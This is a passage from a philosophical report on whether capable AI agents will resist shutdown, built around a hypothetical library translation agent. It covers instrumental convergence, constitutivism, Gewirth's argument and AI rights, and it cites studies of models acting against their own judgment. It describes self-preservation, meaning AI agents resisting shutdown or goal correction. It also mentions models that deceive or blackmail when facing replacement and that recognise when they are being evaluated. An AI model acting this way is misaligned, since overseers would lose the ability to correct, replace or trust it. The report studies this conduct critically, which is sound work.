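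An agent that really gives up its goal no longer needs to survive to achieve it. Whether it then becomes easier to switch off depends on what replaces the goal. If the archive agent stops caring about anything, it has no reason to resist on Friday. But Everitt and colleagues mention the worry that an intelligent agent would swap its goal for something trivially achievable and then strive only to survive. Once their chess agent has given itself full marks, it only needs to stop anyone from changing its utility function back. Agents that readily change their goals could therefore be especially hard to switch off.

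### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* also treats convergence normatively, but as a claim about reasons. On a widely held view, you have an instrumental reason to do something if and only if it promotes one of your goals. For example, if you want to stay dry, you have an instrumental reason to put up your umbrella, unless it is full of holes. So if acquiring huge amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them.

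Sharadin accepts this view of reasons but asks what "promotes" means. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, but we then need to know what to compare the action with.

Testing whether an action promotes a goal by asking if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would gives the wrong result in some cases. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing further, because any follow-up will lead to rejection. Doing nothing promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Comparing the action with not doing it also causes problems. Suppose Artie can get the job by emailing either the department chair or the dean, and will email the dean if he doesn't email the chair. Emailing the chair then guarantees the job but doesn't make it any more likely, so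 by this test it doesn't promote the goal.

Another option is to compare the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it. Artie, now in the job, wants tenure. He has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, in which case his chance of tenure is 95%. He has a 10% chance of publishing sporadically, in which case it is 75%, and a 2% chance of not publishing at all, in which case it is 0.1%. His overall chance of tenure is therefore about 91%. If he publishes sporadically, it falls to 75%, so this test implies that publishing sporadically works against his goal. That is absurd, since publishing sporadically is far better for his chances than not publishing.

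Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative action. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with not publishing at all, but not compared with publishing regularly. The claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the alternative. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor a rival one, based on how well an action fits a goal, supports Bostrom's alarming conclusion.

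Whether survival promotes an agent's goal depends on the alternative. Suppose a library uses an AI agent to translate the letters in its archive, and the agent's only goal is that the letters get translated. The chance that they are all translated by the end of the month is 90% if the agent stays on, 95% if a new system replaces it, and zero if the library puts it in storage without replacing it. Staying on promotes the agent's goal compared with going into storage, but not compared with handing over to the new system.

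A forecast can deal with this without a theory of promotion. Tarsney starts from an agent's options, how much it values each outcome, and the assumption that it picks the option with the highest expected utility. Such an agent can compare a 90% chance with a 95% chance without knowing what "promotes" means. Tarsney admits that the assumption is substantial, but it is about how the agent chooses, so evidence about the agent's choices can count for or against it.

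Forecasters can still use Sharadin's point as a reminder to consider the agent's alternatives. A forecaster who compares survival only with storage will expect the archive agent to resist even when it has a better successor.

Showing that an agent has a reason to survive wouldn't remove the need for this comparison, either. Sharadin thinks that such reasons, if they exist, are likely to be very weak. An agent with a very weak reason to stay on might well have a stronger one to let the library proceed.

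### From "will survive" to "has reason to survive"

If the forecast is correct, and for years capable agents with all sorts of goals avoid shutdown whenever they easily can, it still would not follow that these agents have good reason to survive or that an agent which accepts shutdown must be irrational.

Raz argues in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. A detective who knows about the goal might correctly predict that he will buy poison, and every poisoner the detective has studied might have done the same. This pattern is good evidence about what poisoners do, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to buy poison.

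Philosophers often describe reasons as passing from ends to means. If you have a reason to attend a conference, you normally have a reason to register for it. Registering is worth doing as a means only because attending is worth doing, so without a reason to attend, you have no such reason to register.

The reason to take a means can also be weaker than the reason to pursue its end. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission, but who probably won't write the review even if he accepts. He may have less reason to accept than a more reliable colleague would. Similarly, if the archive agent would probably spend an extra week stuck on one illegible postcard, the value of the translations gives it little reason to ask for the week.

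In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a doctor is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve the pain. A second drug would neutralize the first, then combine with it to relieve the pain in a different way. The second drug would help cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it, because the patient will be fine without it. If the new system is sure to translate the letters just as well and as soon, the archive agent's survival looks a lot like the second drug.

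Some philosophers think that an agent's strongest desires determine what it has reason to do. On their view, a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else, and can start one by pressing a button, ought to intend to press it. They could also say that an archive agent whose strongest desire is to finish the letters *itself* has a reason to survive. But the agent would have that reason only because of the desire, and only for as long as the desire lasted. Having the reason also wouldn't determine whether the library owes the agent anything.

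Instrumental convergence concerns survival only as a means to an agent's goals. An agent's survival might matter for some other reason, for instance because its life is good in itself, but instrumental convergence can't show this.

Even if resistance is very common, it doesn't follow that accepting shutdown is irrational. In the earlier calculation with four possible outcomes, an agent with random values had a 3/4 chance of preferring to stay on. The remaining quarter of such agents value the shutdown outcome most, so when they accept shutdown, they are choosing just as well as the agents that resist.

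Developers might try to give agents such goals deliberately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) concerns *corrigible* goals, roughly those that give an agent no incentive to prevent people from updating them. The paper calls a corrigible goal *interruptible* if the possibility of an update through a designated channel never changes which actions are best. With an interruptible goal, the archive agent would work on the same letter on Thursday morning whether or not the staff might change its goal that afternoon. Developers would also need to avoid giving the agent an incentive to get its goal changed. If the agent had neither incentive, it would serve its own goal perfectly well by accepting an update.

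An agent that still intends to finish its work itself can be irrational in accepting shutdown. But to show that a particular agent is irrational, we would have to find out what it intends and believes, and we can't determine that from statistics about how other agents behave.

Even then, it wouldn't follow that the agent ought to resist. Way points out that someone who intends to ride the rollercoaster can be irrational if they don't intend to stand in line, even if they ought not to be at the fair at all. If the archive agent ought to leave the decision to the library, it could be irrational in this way and still do what it ought to do on Friday.

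## Whether AI systems are agents in the sense the normative arguments need

This report has so far treated the archive agent as an agent without much argument. Gewirth's reasoning starts with a speaker who can truthfully say "I am doing something voluntarily, for a purpose I have chosen." If the archive agent can't truthfully say that, the reasoning doesn't apply to it, even if we accept every later step.

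Philosophers have argued since 2006 about a being in roughly this position, though they had in mind an imaginary sceptic rather than software.

### Enoch's shmagent

David Enoch compares being an agent with playing chess. The rules and aim of chess determine which move is correct. But if the building is about to collapse, the player should leave, and has no reason to advance the rook even if that is the correct move. The rules matter only to someone who has a reason to play, and that reason can't come from the rules themselves.

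Enoch thinks constitutivists have shown only that *if* you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to follow agency's norms. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent that lacks the feature from which constitutivists derive norms. If Korsgaard told it that acting means making oneself into a unified agent, it could reply that it is happy being a shmagent and ask why it should be an agent instead.

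In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replies that agency isn't like chess. Chess players can consider whether to go on playing without making a chess move, but considering whether to be an agent is already an exercise of agency. So is every ordinary activity, including pretending. Even people who decide to end their own agency rely on its standards while they weigh the decision and choose the means. So a shmagent that asks for reasons is an agent, and one that is truly indifferent isn't asking for anything. Ferrero thinks an indifferent shmagent making the sounds of Enoch's speech would challenge constitutivism no more than a trained parrot would.

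In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) also defends constitutivism, but thinks agency is easy to escape, for example by falling asleep or getting hit by a bus. Silverstein compares agency to an office, which a person can leave only by doing something in it, but which isn't therefore a prison. On this view, agents don't need a reason to be agents, because the norms already apply to them.

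Silverstein then separates two versions of the shmagent's question. The first is whether to remain an agent, which an agent can sensibly ask and answer by agency's own norms. The second is what reasons a non-agent has to become an agent. A non-agent can't sensibly ask this, because only something that can act for reasons has reasons to act.

An agent sometimes has good reason not to remain an agent, as when a soldier jumps on a grenade to save comrades. Even if the norms of agency have all the authority constitutivists claim, an agent following them may have reason to stop being one. Showing that these norms apply to the archive agent therefore wouldn't show that it must try to stay on.

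Enoch has also objected that "you can't help doing this" doesn't imply "you should do this", any more than "you are doing this" does. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, thinks this objection doesn't apply to Ferrero, who uses inescapability to block the shmagent's question and relies on other arguments to derive norms. Leffler raises a different worry, using imaginary Martians who are intelligent and well informed, and who weigh the facts for and against each option before deciding. Their beliefs and desires explain everything they do. They never ask whether everyone could act on a given principle, a test Korsgaard thinks is part of acting at all. Her theory therefore implies that the Martians aren't agents and have no reasons. But they seem to have reasons, and they could well ask whether to become agents.

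Constitutivists can answer that the Martians have only something that resembles reasons. Leffler finds this unconvincing, since whatever the Martians have plays the same role in their deliberation as reasons play in ours. The dispute is about how much of normativity constitutivism explains, but an engineer might also build something like the Martians.

### When someone builds the shmagent

Ferrero and Silverstein both accept that there can be beings without the constitutive feature. Such beings don't threaten their arguments, because something that takes no part in giving and asking for reasons can't challenge the authority of norms. But a forecaster still cares what such beings can do. Even if a system merely recited Enoch's speech, the librarians would want to know whether it could disable the shutdown script.

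Even if the shmagency objection fails and agency's norms bind every agent, we would still have to show that the archive agent has the feature those norms come from before applying them to it. If it lacks that feature, the argument doesn't cover it, and constitutivism gives no grounds for predicting whether it will guard its memory and power supply or be indifferent to them.

Both philosophers doubt that a being without the feature would look much like an agent. Ferrero expects a lasting resemblance only in extraordinary circumstances. Silverstein says that calling such a being very similar to an agent is like calling a game with no pieces, no board and different rules very similar to chess. Their doubt seems reasonable for beings that arise by chance. But developers train language models on enormous amounts of text by human agents and then reward answers that people find helpful, so it is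 no coincidence that the models write like agents. For the same reason, such writing is weaker evidence that a model has whatever produces it in people than it would be if a Martian wrote it.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks the structure of action is an engineering problem. As Walden explains in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (2018), Millgram compares theories of action with styles of programming. Structured programming was an achievement, and it would be crazy to argue about whether all programs are structured by metaphysical necessity. Millgram would rather ask which ways of controlling action we can design and what we would gain from each. Walden doubts that this leaves agency with no nature, because the ability to redesign oneself might be its nature.

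The comparison fits AI systems almost literally, whatever its merits for humans. One company might build an archive agent that reviews its goals before every job and drops those it can't justify. Another might build an agent that, like the Martian, does no such review. If the two translate equally well and both resist shutdown on Friday, the most likely explanation is something they share, such as wanting to finish the letters. The review would explain little, since only one of them does it. A system could also stop reviewing its goals without being shut down. Ferrero mentions that a person might turn into a creature that simply follows its desires, and a night of retraining might do the same to an AI system.

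### How much agency each argument needs

Of these arguments, instrumental convergence requires the least agency. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* measures agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks out certain states in many different situations, so that attributing goals to it helps predict its behavior. By this standard, bacteria and chess programs have goals, but pocket calculators don't. Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as a condition for power-seeking.

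Predicting self-preservation requires a little more than this minimum. An archive agent might work by *habitual control*, having learned that opening the next file tends to bring good results, without representing the finished translation. It could not then notice that Friday's shutdown threatens the translation. With what Dung calls *goal-directed control*, it would represent possible outcomes and how its actions lead to them. If it can also plan, it can value a step for what the step makes possible later. Omohundro's chess robot needs nothing more. These abilities come in degrees, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* argues that the strength of the case for convergence depends on the agents' likely goals and on how rational they are.

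Gewirth's argument requires voluntary, purposive action. Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000), in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, define an agent as something that voluntarily pursues purposes it has freely chosen. They think agency partly involves certain mental capacities, so a mindless automaton could behave exactly like an agent without being one. An agent in their sense must also be able to waive its rights.

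Korsgaard's argument requires an agent that can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. This roughly matches the top of Dung's intentionality dimension, where a system represents its reasons as reasons, reflects on them, and approves or rejects them. The chess robot doesn't evaluate whether chess is worth playing, so Korsgaard's argument doesn't apply to it, though the robot may be just as dangerous to its engineer.

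It is unclear whether adding reflection would make resistance more likely. Dung notes that a system able to revise its goals might be harder to predict and control, but that other philosophers expect reflective systems to be less prone to dangerous power-seeking. After reflecting, the archive agent might decide that the letters matter more than the librarians' wishes, or the reverse.

### What current systems can do

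In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of bacteria. A bacterium keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, whereas an AI system optimizes outcomes its designers specified in advance.

Formosa and colleagues think full autonomy requires, among other things, setting one's own goals, choosing among worthwhile options and reflecting critically on one's values. A man stuck in a pit who can only decide when to drink his drop of water isn't directing his own life. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under strong oppression, because both have values that others imposed on them and that they can't criticize. They don't think a language model can have any self-respect, even though it can write "I respect myself".

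The objection that AI systems' goals are designed seems to prove too much, because it also applies to bacteria, which got the goal of survival from natural selection. Some of the other evidence concerns chatbots that only react to prompts. Dung likewise gives ChatGPT low marks because it waited for a prompt and could only produce text. An agent that spends weeks working in a library's files, running its own searches and correcting its own mistakes, scores much higher on Dung's criteria for autonomy and efficacy. The objection about critical reflection is harder to dismiss, because a system can do all of this without questioning its task.

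In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of this fairly independently. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has a little agency, and a coding agent has much more. People still set most of these systems' final goals, but the systems work out the intermediate steps, which Chai and Railton warn can include avoiding being turned off. They don't think AI agents have a unified self, but they don't see this as much of a problem, because corporations don't have one either and we still hold them to norms.

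This work suggests that some current systems choose means to ends well enough for the convergence forecast to cover them. It is harder to judge whether they meet Gewirth's requirement. The archive agent translates letters because the library told it to, but that doesn't rule out agency, since many employees are also assigned their tasks. It matters more whether the agent could consider the job and refuse it. Even if it could, Beyleveld and Pattinson would say that observation cannot prove it has the mental capacities an agent needs.

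The archive agent could easily write a page about whether old letters are worth translating and conclude that they are. The page would be good evidence that the agent meets Korsgaard's requirement of reflective endorsement only if the conclusion affected what the agent did next. Researchers could swap the conclusion for its opposite and see whether the agent stopped work. If it carried on translating, the page had probably not influenced its decision to continue. Dung suggests combining explicit verbal reasoning with methods that track a system's internal representations, which could help to catch such cases.

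Chai and Railton also predict that AI agents in general will care about having the freedom, security and resources to pursue their goals. This list is very close to Gewirth's freedom and well-being, but Chai and Railton are forecasting what will motivate agents. They add that the full answer depends on each agent's reward function. This qualification matters because an agent could have all seven capacities and a goal that expires at a set time.

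### Thin agency and thick agency

Some critics think constitutivists equivocate about agency. As Walden puts the charge, constitutivists use a completely general notion of agency to argue that nobody can escape it, then switch to a particular, optional kind when they derive norms. The general, or thin, notion covers anything that can act for reasons. Korsgaard's thick notion also includes a commitment to acting on principles that everyone could share.

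Leffler replies that the charge begs the question. Korsgaard thinks anything that acts in the relevant sense has reflection and principles, so a critic can't refute her by assuming a minimal kind of agency that lacks them.

That is fair, but Korsgaard still has to show that the agency nobody can escape is agency as she describes it, and Ferrero's argument doesn't establish that. Ferrero relies on a general concept of agency, roughly the capacity to respond to reasons and to ask for and give them, and explicitly leaves aside whether substantive norms follow. Korsgaard and Velleman offer rival accounts of what the concept amounts to. So even if Ferrero is right that nobody can escape agency in the general sense, the norms depend on one of the disputed accounts.

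This gap is easy to overlook in humans, because people who make plans and give reasons for them can usually also question their own desires. AI systems may be able to plan and give reasons without being able to question what they want. Suppose the archive agent plans, explains its choices and adjusts them when the librarians give it good reasons, but can't question its goal. If it is an agent, then being an agent doesn't require the reflection that Korsgaard's argument starts from. If it isn't, her conclusion doesn't cover everything that plans and gives reasons. In either case, her argument doesn't show what every advanced AI must value.

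The charge is much weaker against stage I of Gewirth's argument, which requires only that an agent have purposes. The later stages require an agent that can also claim and waive rights.

Walden proposes that agency resembles art. Artists keep making things that earlier audiences wouldn't have recognized as art, and people keep arguing about where the limits are. If the limits of agency are similarly open to dispute, no one can establish that a particular principle binds every agent. Meanwhile, the librarians still have to decide how to treat the system in their archive.

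### Treating a system as an agent to be safe

Beyleveld and Pattinson propose a way to decide how to treat a possible agent without knowing whether it is one. They argue that each agent knows of its own agency directly but can never prove that anyone else isn't an automaton. A librarian who treats an automaton as an agent restricts herself needlessly, but if she treats an agent as an automaton, she denies it rights it has. Since the PGC is binding without exception, taking an avoidable risk of violating it is itself a violation. So she must treat anything that displays the characteristics and behaviour of an agent, an *ostensible agent*, as an agent. Beyleveld and Pattinson call this a version of Pascal's wager.

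Young children and non-human animals display only some of those characteristics, and the librarian owes them protection in proportion to the probability that they are agents. If she can't avoid failing one of two beings, and the failure would be the same for either, she should fail the one less likely to be an agent.

A Gewirthian can extend this reasoning to AI systems:

1. In safety tests, some systems deceive or blackmail people when they face replacement.
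2. This behaviour serves a purpose and varies with the circumstances, so it is evidence of at least partial ostensible agency.
3. Nobody can rule out that such a system is an agent, so people should treat it as one unless doing so creates a greater risk of harm to other agents.
4. Humans are much more probably agents, and their lives rank above less basic goods.
5. So if keeping the system on endangers people, they may shut it down, unless a milder measure such as cutting off its network access would be enough.

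The same ranking supports protecting people in advance, for example by making operators liable for harm their systems cause, even when nobody can show negligence.

Step 2 is the weakest. Omohundro's robot would resist shutdown without having freely chosen any purpose, so resistance is poor evidence of agency in Gewirth's sense. An agent in that sense may also be willing to be shut down. If resistance counted as a sign of agency and acceptance didn't, an archive agent that blackmailed the head librarian to avoid shutdown would earn more protection than one that wrote helpful notes for its successor. Better evidence would be that the system weighs its purposes and sometimes changes them, whether or not it resists shutdown.

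The permission to shut the system down is also less secure than it looks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the archive agent is an agent, in which case deleting it would be like killing it, and a 0.1% chance that leaving it on will kill one person. If we just multiply, the expected loss is 0.1 lives from deleting it and 0.001 from leaving it on. Precaution would then forbid deletion, even though the librarians are far more likely to be agents than the software is. Beyleveld and Pattinson leave how to weigh such harms to later work. The library could probably avoid the problem by pausing the system and keeping its files.

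### Rights for the sake of human safety

Other arguments for giving AI systems rights don't require them to be agents in Gewirth's or Korsgaard's sense. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) argues that once a system poses enough strategic risk, people have good reason to limit how they coerce, delete and use it, even if they doubt it has any moral status. The argument rests partly on tests in which leading models used deception and blackmail when something threatened their goals or continued operation. It also rests on the claim that nobody can reliably predict how such systems will behave across contexts, especially once they can tell when people are evaluating them.

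Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, forecast that human-level systems will have goals that humans don't share, and that the resulting competition will risk catastrophic violence. They propose giving such systems economic rights so that the systems can trade with people. Both sides would then have more to gain from many small exchanges than from fighting, much as trade gives countries a reason to keep the peace.

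In these arguments, the forecast gives humans a reason to act regardless of what the systems are owed. A farmer might leave elephants a path across a field because they would otherwise trample the fence, but would no longer have this reason if the elephants moved away. Similarly, if the archive agent would never resist, the library has no prudential reason to offer it anything. But a Gewirthian who thinks the system is probably an agent would still think the library owes it something.

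If the library had a reliable off switch that was easy to use, it might be more prudent to use that than to grant rights. If the agent is likely to seek power, giving it property could make it more dangerous, so the case for economic rights depends on trade restraining the agent more than wealth strengthens it.

A concession also works only if the system cares about what it is offered and believes the promise. An archive agent that cares only about getting the letters translated would gain little from a guarantee that the library will keep its files in storage. A Gewirthian might protect those files anyway, because the agent would need its memory for any purpose. A librarian who only wants to avoid trouble on Friday would do better to show the agent that the new system can read the handwriting.

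## Whether a capable agent does what rationality requires of it

Suppose the archive agent is an agent in whatever sense the arguments need, and that one of them is sound, so that reason requires it to value its own agency. To forecast that it will resist on Friday, we still need four linking premises:

- The agent accepts that it must value its agency.
- Accepting this gives it a motive.
- The motive outweighs its other motives, such as wanting to do as the library asks.
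- In this case, the motive favours staying on.

Any of these could be false. The agent might never have considered the question. It might agree that it should value its agency but do nothing about it, just as people often don't do what they think they should. It might care a little about its agency and much more about the librarians. Or it might object strongly to false dictionaries and still be content to stop.

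Capability helps most with acceptance. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that an intellect far beyond ours should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them, since humans can. They think the usual argument for AI catastrophe confuses two kinds of intelligence, one like ours and one that only finds ways to reach a given goal. If the archive agent had the human-like kind, it could work through Gewirth's argument and change its goals as a result.

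A forecaster needs to know how likely a capable agent is to do what rationality requires of it. Müller and Cannon's evidence is only that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They also say that decision theory describes how rational people should choose and is of little use for predicting how people do choose.

Intelligent people also disagree about these arguments. Williams understood Gewirth's argument well and rejected it. An agent is most likely to accept stage I, which most critics grant, but it can satisfy stage I by being willing to lose some of its ability to act.

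### Reasons that move us so far as we are rational

The best case for expecting an agent to be motivated by an argument it accepts comes from Korsgaard's *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She is answering followers of David Hume, who thought reason can work out how to get what we want but can't move us by itself. Korsgaard agrees that a consideration is a reason only if it can motivate people, but she means rational people. When a rational person sees that an argument is sound, they believe its conclusion, and we don't look for an extra desire to explain the belief. She thinks rational agents respond to reasons for action in the same way.

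As Russell explains in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Korsgaard allows that rage, grief or illness can stop reasons from motivating us. She even thinks we can imagine a being that works out the means to its ends but isn't motivated by the result. A program that prints excellent schedules and never carries one out might be such a being.

So she claims that the archive agent will be moved *so far as it is rational*. To predict anything from this, we would have to know how rational the agent is, and we cannot learn that from her argument.

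Russell objects that Korsgaard leaves the source of motivation unexplained. She looks for a psychological cause when reasons fail to move someone, but when they succeed, she says only that the person is rational. Russell compares this to holding a flame to something flammable. If it doesn't catch, we might find that it was damp, but we could still want to know how flames set fire to things at all.

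Whether the archive agent does what rationality requires of it is partly an engineering question. Something in the trained system has to turn the conclusion "I ought to protect my memory" into a command that protects it. A sound argument for the conclusion doesn't show that training has produced such a mechanism.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard rejects the view that an agent's real end is whatever it pursues. That view would close the gap between what rationality requires and what the agent does by definition. But if we infer people's ends from their conduct, no one can ever count as failing to take the means to their end, and the requirement to take them stops being a norm.

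Her example is Howard, whom Sinhababu (2011) discusses in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. Howard is in his thirties and will die by fifty unless he has a course of injections now. He wants to live and agrees that a long, happy life is worth more than avoiding the injections. But he refuses them because he is terrified of needles.

Howard accepts that he should preserve himself and has a motive to do so, but that motive is outweighed. A prediction of his behaviour based on what reason required of him would have been wrong.

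Sinhababu thinks a Humean can explain this. On his account, what Howard does depends on how strongly his desires push him at that moment, while what it is rational for him to do depends on how strong they are in general. Vivid images strengthen the push, and Howard can picture the needle much more clearly than his sixtieth birthday. Similarly, someone trying to quit smoking may want to quit more than to smoke, but still stay out of smoky rooms because the smell would lead them to smoke.

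This account helps predict when people will act against their better judgment, but the prediction comes from facts about human imagination. An archive agent might have quite different weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to whichever message it read last.

### Motivational internalism

Motivational internalism holds that a judgment about what one ought to do always brings some motivation, which seems to be the premise a forecaster needs. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses an argument by Olle Häggström that relies on internalism. If there are objective moral truths and we can know them, a superintelligence would know them too. If internalism is also true, that knowledge would motivate it to act morally. We could similarly argue that an archive agent that accepts Gewirth's conclusion will be motivated to protect its agency.

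In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% favoured the opposite view. Many internalists hold only a weaker version, on which the judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or on which other things can defeat the motivation. A superintelligence might not meet those conditions.

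Dung argues that even the strong version predicts nothing, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but not care at all about being moral. A strong internalist would say that she doesn't really judge that she ought to do anything and is only using the words, but this doesn't make her any more likely to keep her promises. Similarly, if a superintelligence wrote that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, strong internalism would imply only that it wasn't sincere.

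Suppose that 60 out of 100 archive agents write that they ought to protect their agency, and 30 of those 60 are motivated to do so. An opponent of internalism would say that all 60 made the judgment but only half were motivated by it. A strong internalist would say that only the 30 motivated agents made the judgment. They disagree about how to describe the other 30, but both would expect the same behaviour from all 100 agents.

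Dung also doubts that knowing what is moral would lead an agent to change its goals, since it would usually judge the change by its current goals. This is a better objection to a forecast based on Korsgaard than to one based on Gewirth. Korsgaard's conclusion would give the archive agent a new end, its own humanity, which might compete with the letters. Under Stage I of Gewirth's argument, the agent would only have to look after what it already needs for the letters.

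### Models that act against their own judgment

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models do what they judge to be wrong. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave several small open models 248 short scenarios in which breaking a rule would bring some advantage. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. If she reports less than 30 minutes, the hospital will get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model is asked in one conversation what Dana should do, and in another it plays Dana and chooses.

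When asked about Dana, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently said she should report 38 minutes, but when it played Dana, it reported 29 in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed the study's screening, it chose the option it had judged wrong most of the time. It did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure.

Two of the models started from the same pretrained network, which Meta and the research institute Ai2 had trained further in different ways. Meta's version acted against its own judgment, but the study did not detect this in Ai2's version. This suggests that whether a model acts on its judgment depends a lot on later training.

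The study probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in an agent that thinks before acting. The models could reason before judging, but had to choose an action with a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson let the two models with a gap reason about the stakes first, their choices moved back towards their own judgments. But reasoning also made OLMo-3 more likely to follow a written rule when the rule harmed someone who wasn't there. An archive agent that reasons carefully about Friday might therefore give more weight to the library's shutdown policy than to Gewirth's argument.

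The same problem can arise without any moral question. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an open OpenAI model move through a small grid to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They read the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity and inferred from its choices which positions it valued. They then measured how much value it lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

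The averages are less convincing than the results involving walls. Before the model reasoned, the inferred values predicted only 29% of its moves in new cases, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from error in estimating the model's values.

These models are small, and more capable ones may be more consistent. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between models' knowledge and their actions widens sharply when they work as autonomous agents, as the archive agent does.

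### Whether capability makes agents coherent

Many people in AI safety expect agents to lose such inconsistencies as they become more capable. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an AI would care about expected utility just because academics like it. The usual answer is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility may end up like Omohundro's traveller, who keeps paying to travel in a circle.

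*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) sets out the argument in full. If an agent's preferences break certain rules, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and competent systems don't accept such trades. So advanced systems will obey the rules, and a theorem shows that any agent that obeys them behaves as if it maximized expected utility.

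Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that philosophers use these trades to argue that agents are *rationally required* to obey the rules, while people in AI safety use them to argue that advanced agents *will*. The second claim needs extra support. Thornley also thinks the trades don't show that advanced agents will obey *completeness*, the rule that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

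Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle it. But you may still be unable to choose, in which case you have a *preferential gap*. This seems to make you exploitable. You could trade the egg and the dollar for the album, then trade the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

You can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, you refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that an agent that can foresee the trades and plan ahead never has to act against its preferences to follow this policy, provided its strict preferences aren't circular.

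The archive agent could have a gap of this kind between stopping on Friday and running until the end of the month. Offering it a few more letters if it stays on wouldn't tip the balance. It could be very good at its job, lose nothing to clever traders, and still have no preference for staying on. (Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if we only want to model behaviour, so this point is still in dispute.)

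Bales has other reasons to doubt that capable systems will be fully coherent. Companies face ruthless competition, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Such a board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if every member has consistent preferences. Companies have kept majority voting anyway, presumably because the flaw rarely does them much harm or because voting has other benefits.

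Removing every such flaw would also take more computation than any system has, because the agent would have to keep a detailed picture of the world perfectly consistent. That computation might be more useful elsewhere. Most real exploitation doesn't involve circular preferences. The archive agent is much more likely to lose its memory to a technician who lies to it than to someone who offers it a clever series of trades.

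Bales does accept the weaker claim that competition and training will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations they often encounter. This seems right, but the archive agent makes thousands of choices about wording and perhaps only one about its own shutdown.

The evidence from current models is mixed. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of models, using their actual choices between tasks. But *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tested whether preferences stay consistent as a statement changes by degrees, found that consistency did not rise steadily with size among the GPT-5.4 models. With reasoning switched on, the smallest model was consistent in 58% of cases, the medium-sized model in 74% and the largest in 59%. Reasoning improved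 all three, and the smallest was consistent in only 25% of cases without it.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models behaved much like textbook rational agents when weighing investments, but often favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label or its position in the list. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between what models prefer and how they behave, and argues that researchers should test the connection instead of assuming it. So even a model that consistently ranks its own survival highly might do little to secure it.

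Coherence also doesn't determine which attitude an agent will change. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, considers an agent that correctly concludes that some software has a security flaw. A normally reliable source then mistakenly warns it that its reasoning was probably bad, and it accepts the warning. It now holds a belief it judges unjustified. A rule against this combination doesn't settle whether it should give up the belief or the judgment. If developers reward it for making the two agree, it might learn to reason better, or it might learn to approve of whatever it already believes.

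An archive agent that thinks it ought to protect its agency, but doesn't care about doing so, could become coherent by starting to care or by deciding that the argument for protecting its agency was wrong. Pressure towards coherence gives us reason to expect one of these changes, but only the first would give the agent a motive to keep itself running.

### Reading goals from behaviour

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett offer a different reason to expect rational behaviour. Both argue that we can't work out what someone believes and wants without assuming that they are mostly rational. If a woman picks up an umbrella and goes out, we conclude that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, because that would explain what she did. If no beliefs and desires could make sense of anything she did, we would have no grounds for saying she had any. So if the archive agent has goals at all, it must generally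 do what serves them.

This is a good argument for expecting agents to be rational most of the time, but a mostly rational agent can still fail on a particular occasion. Howard refuses the injections, and he is still easy to understand because most of what he does is sensible.

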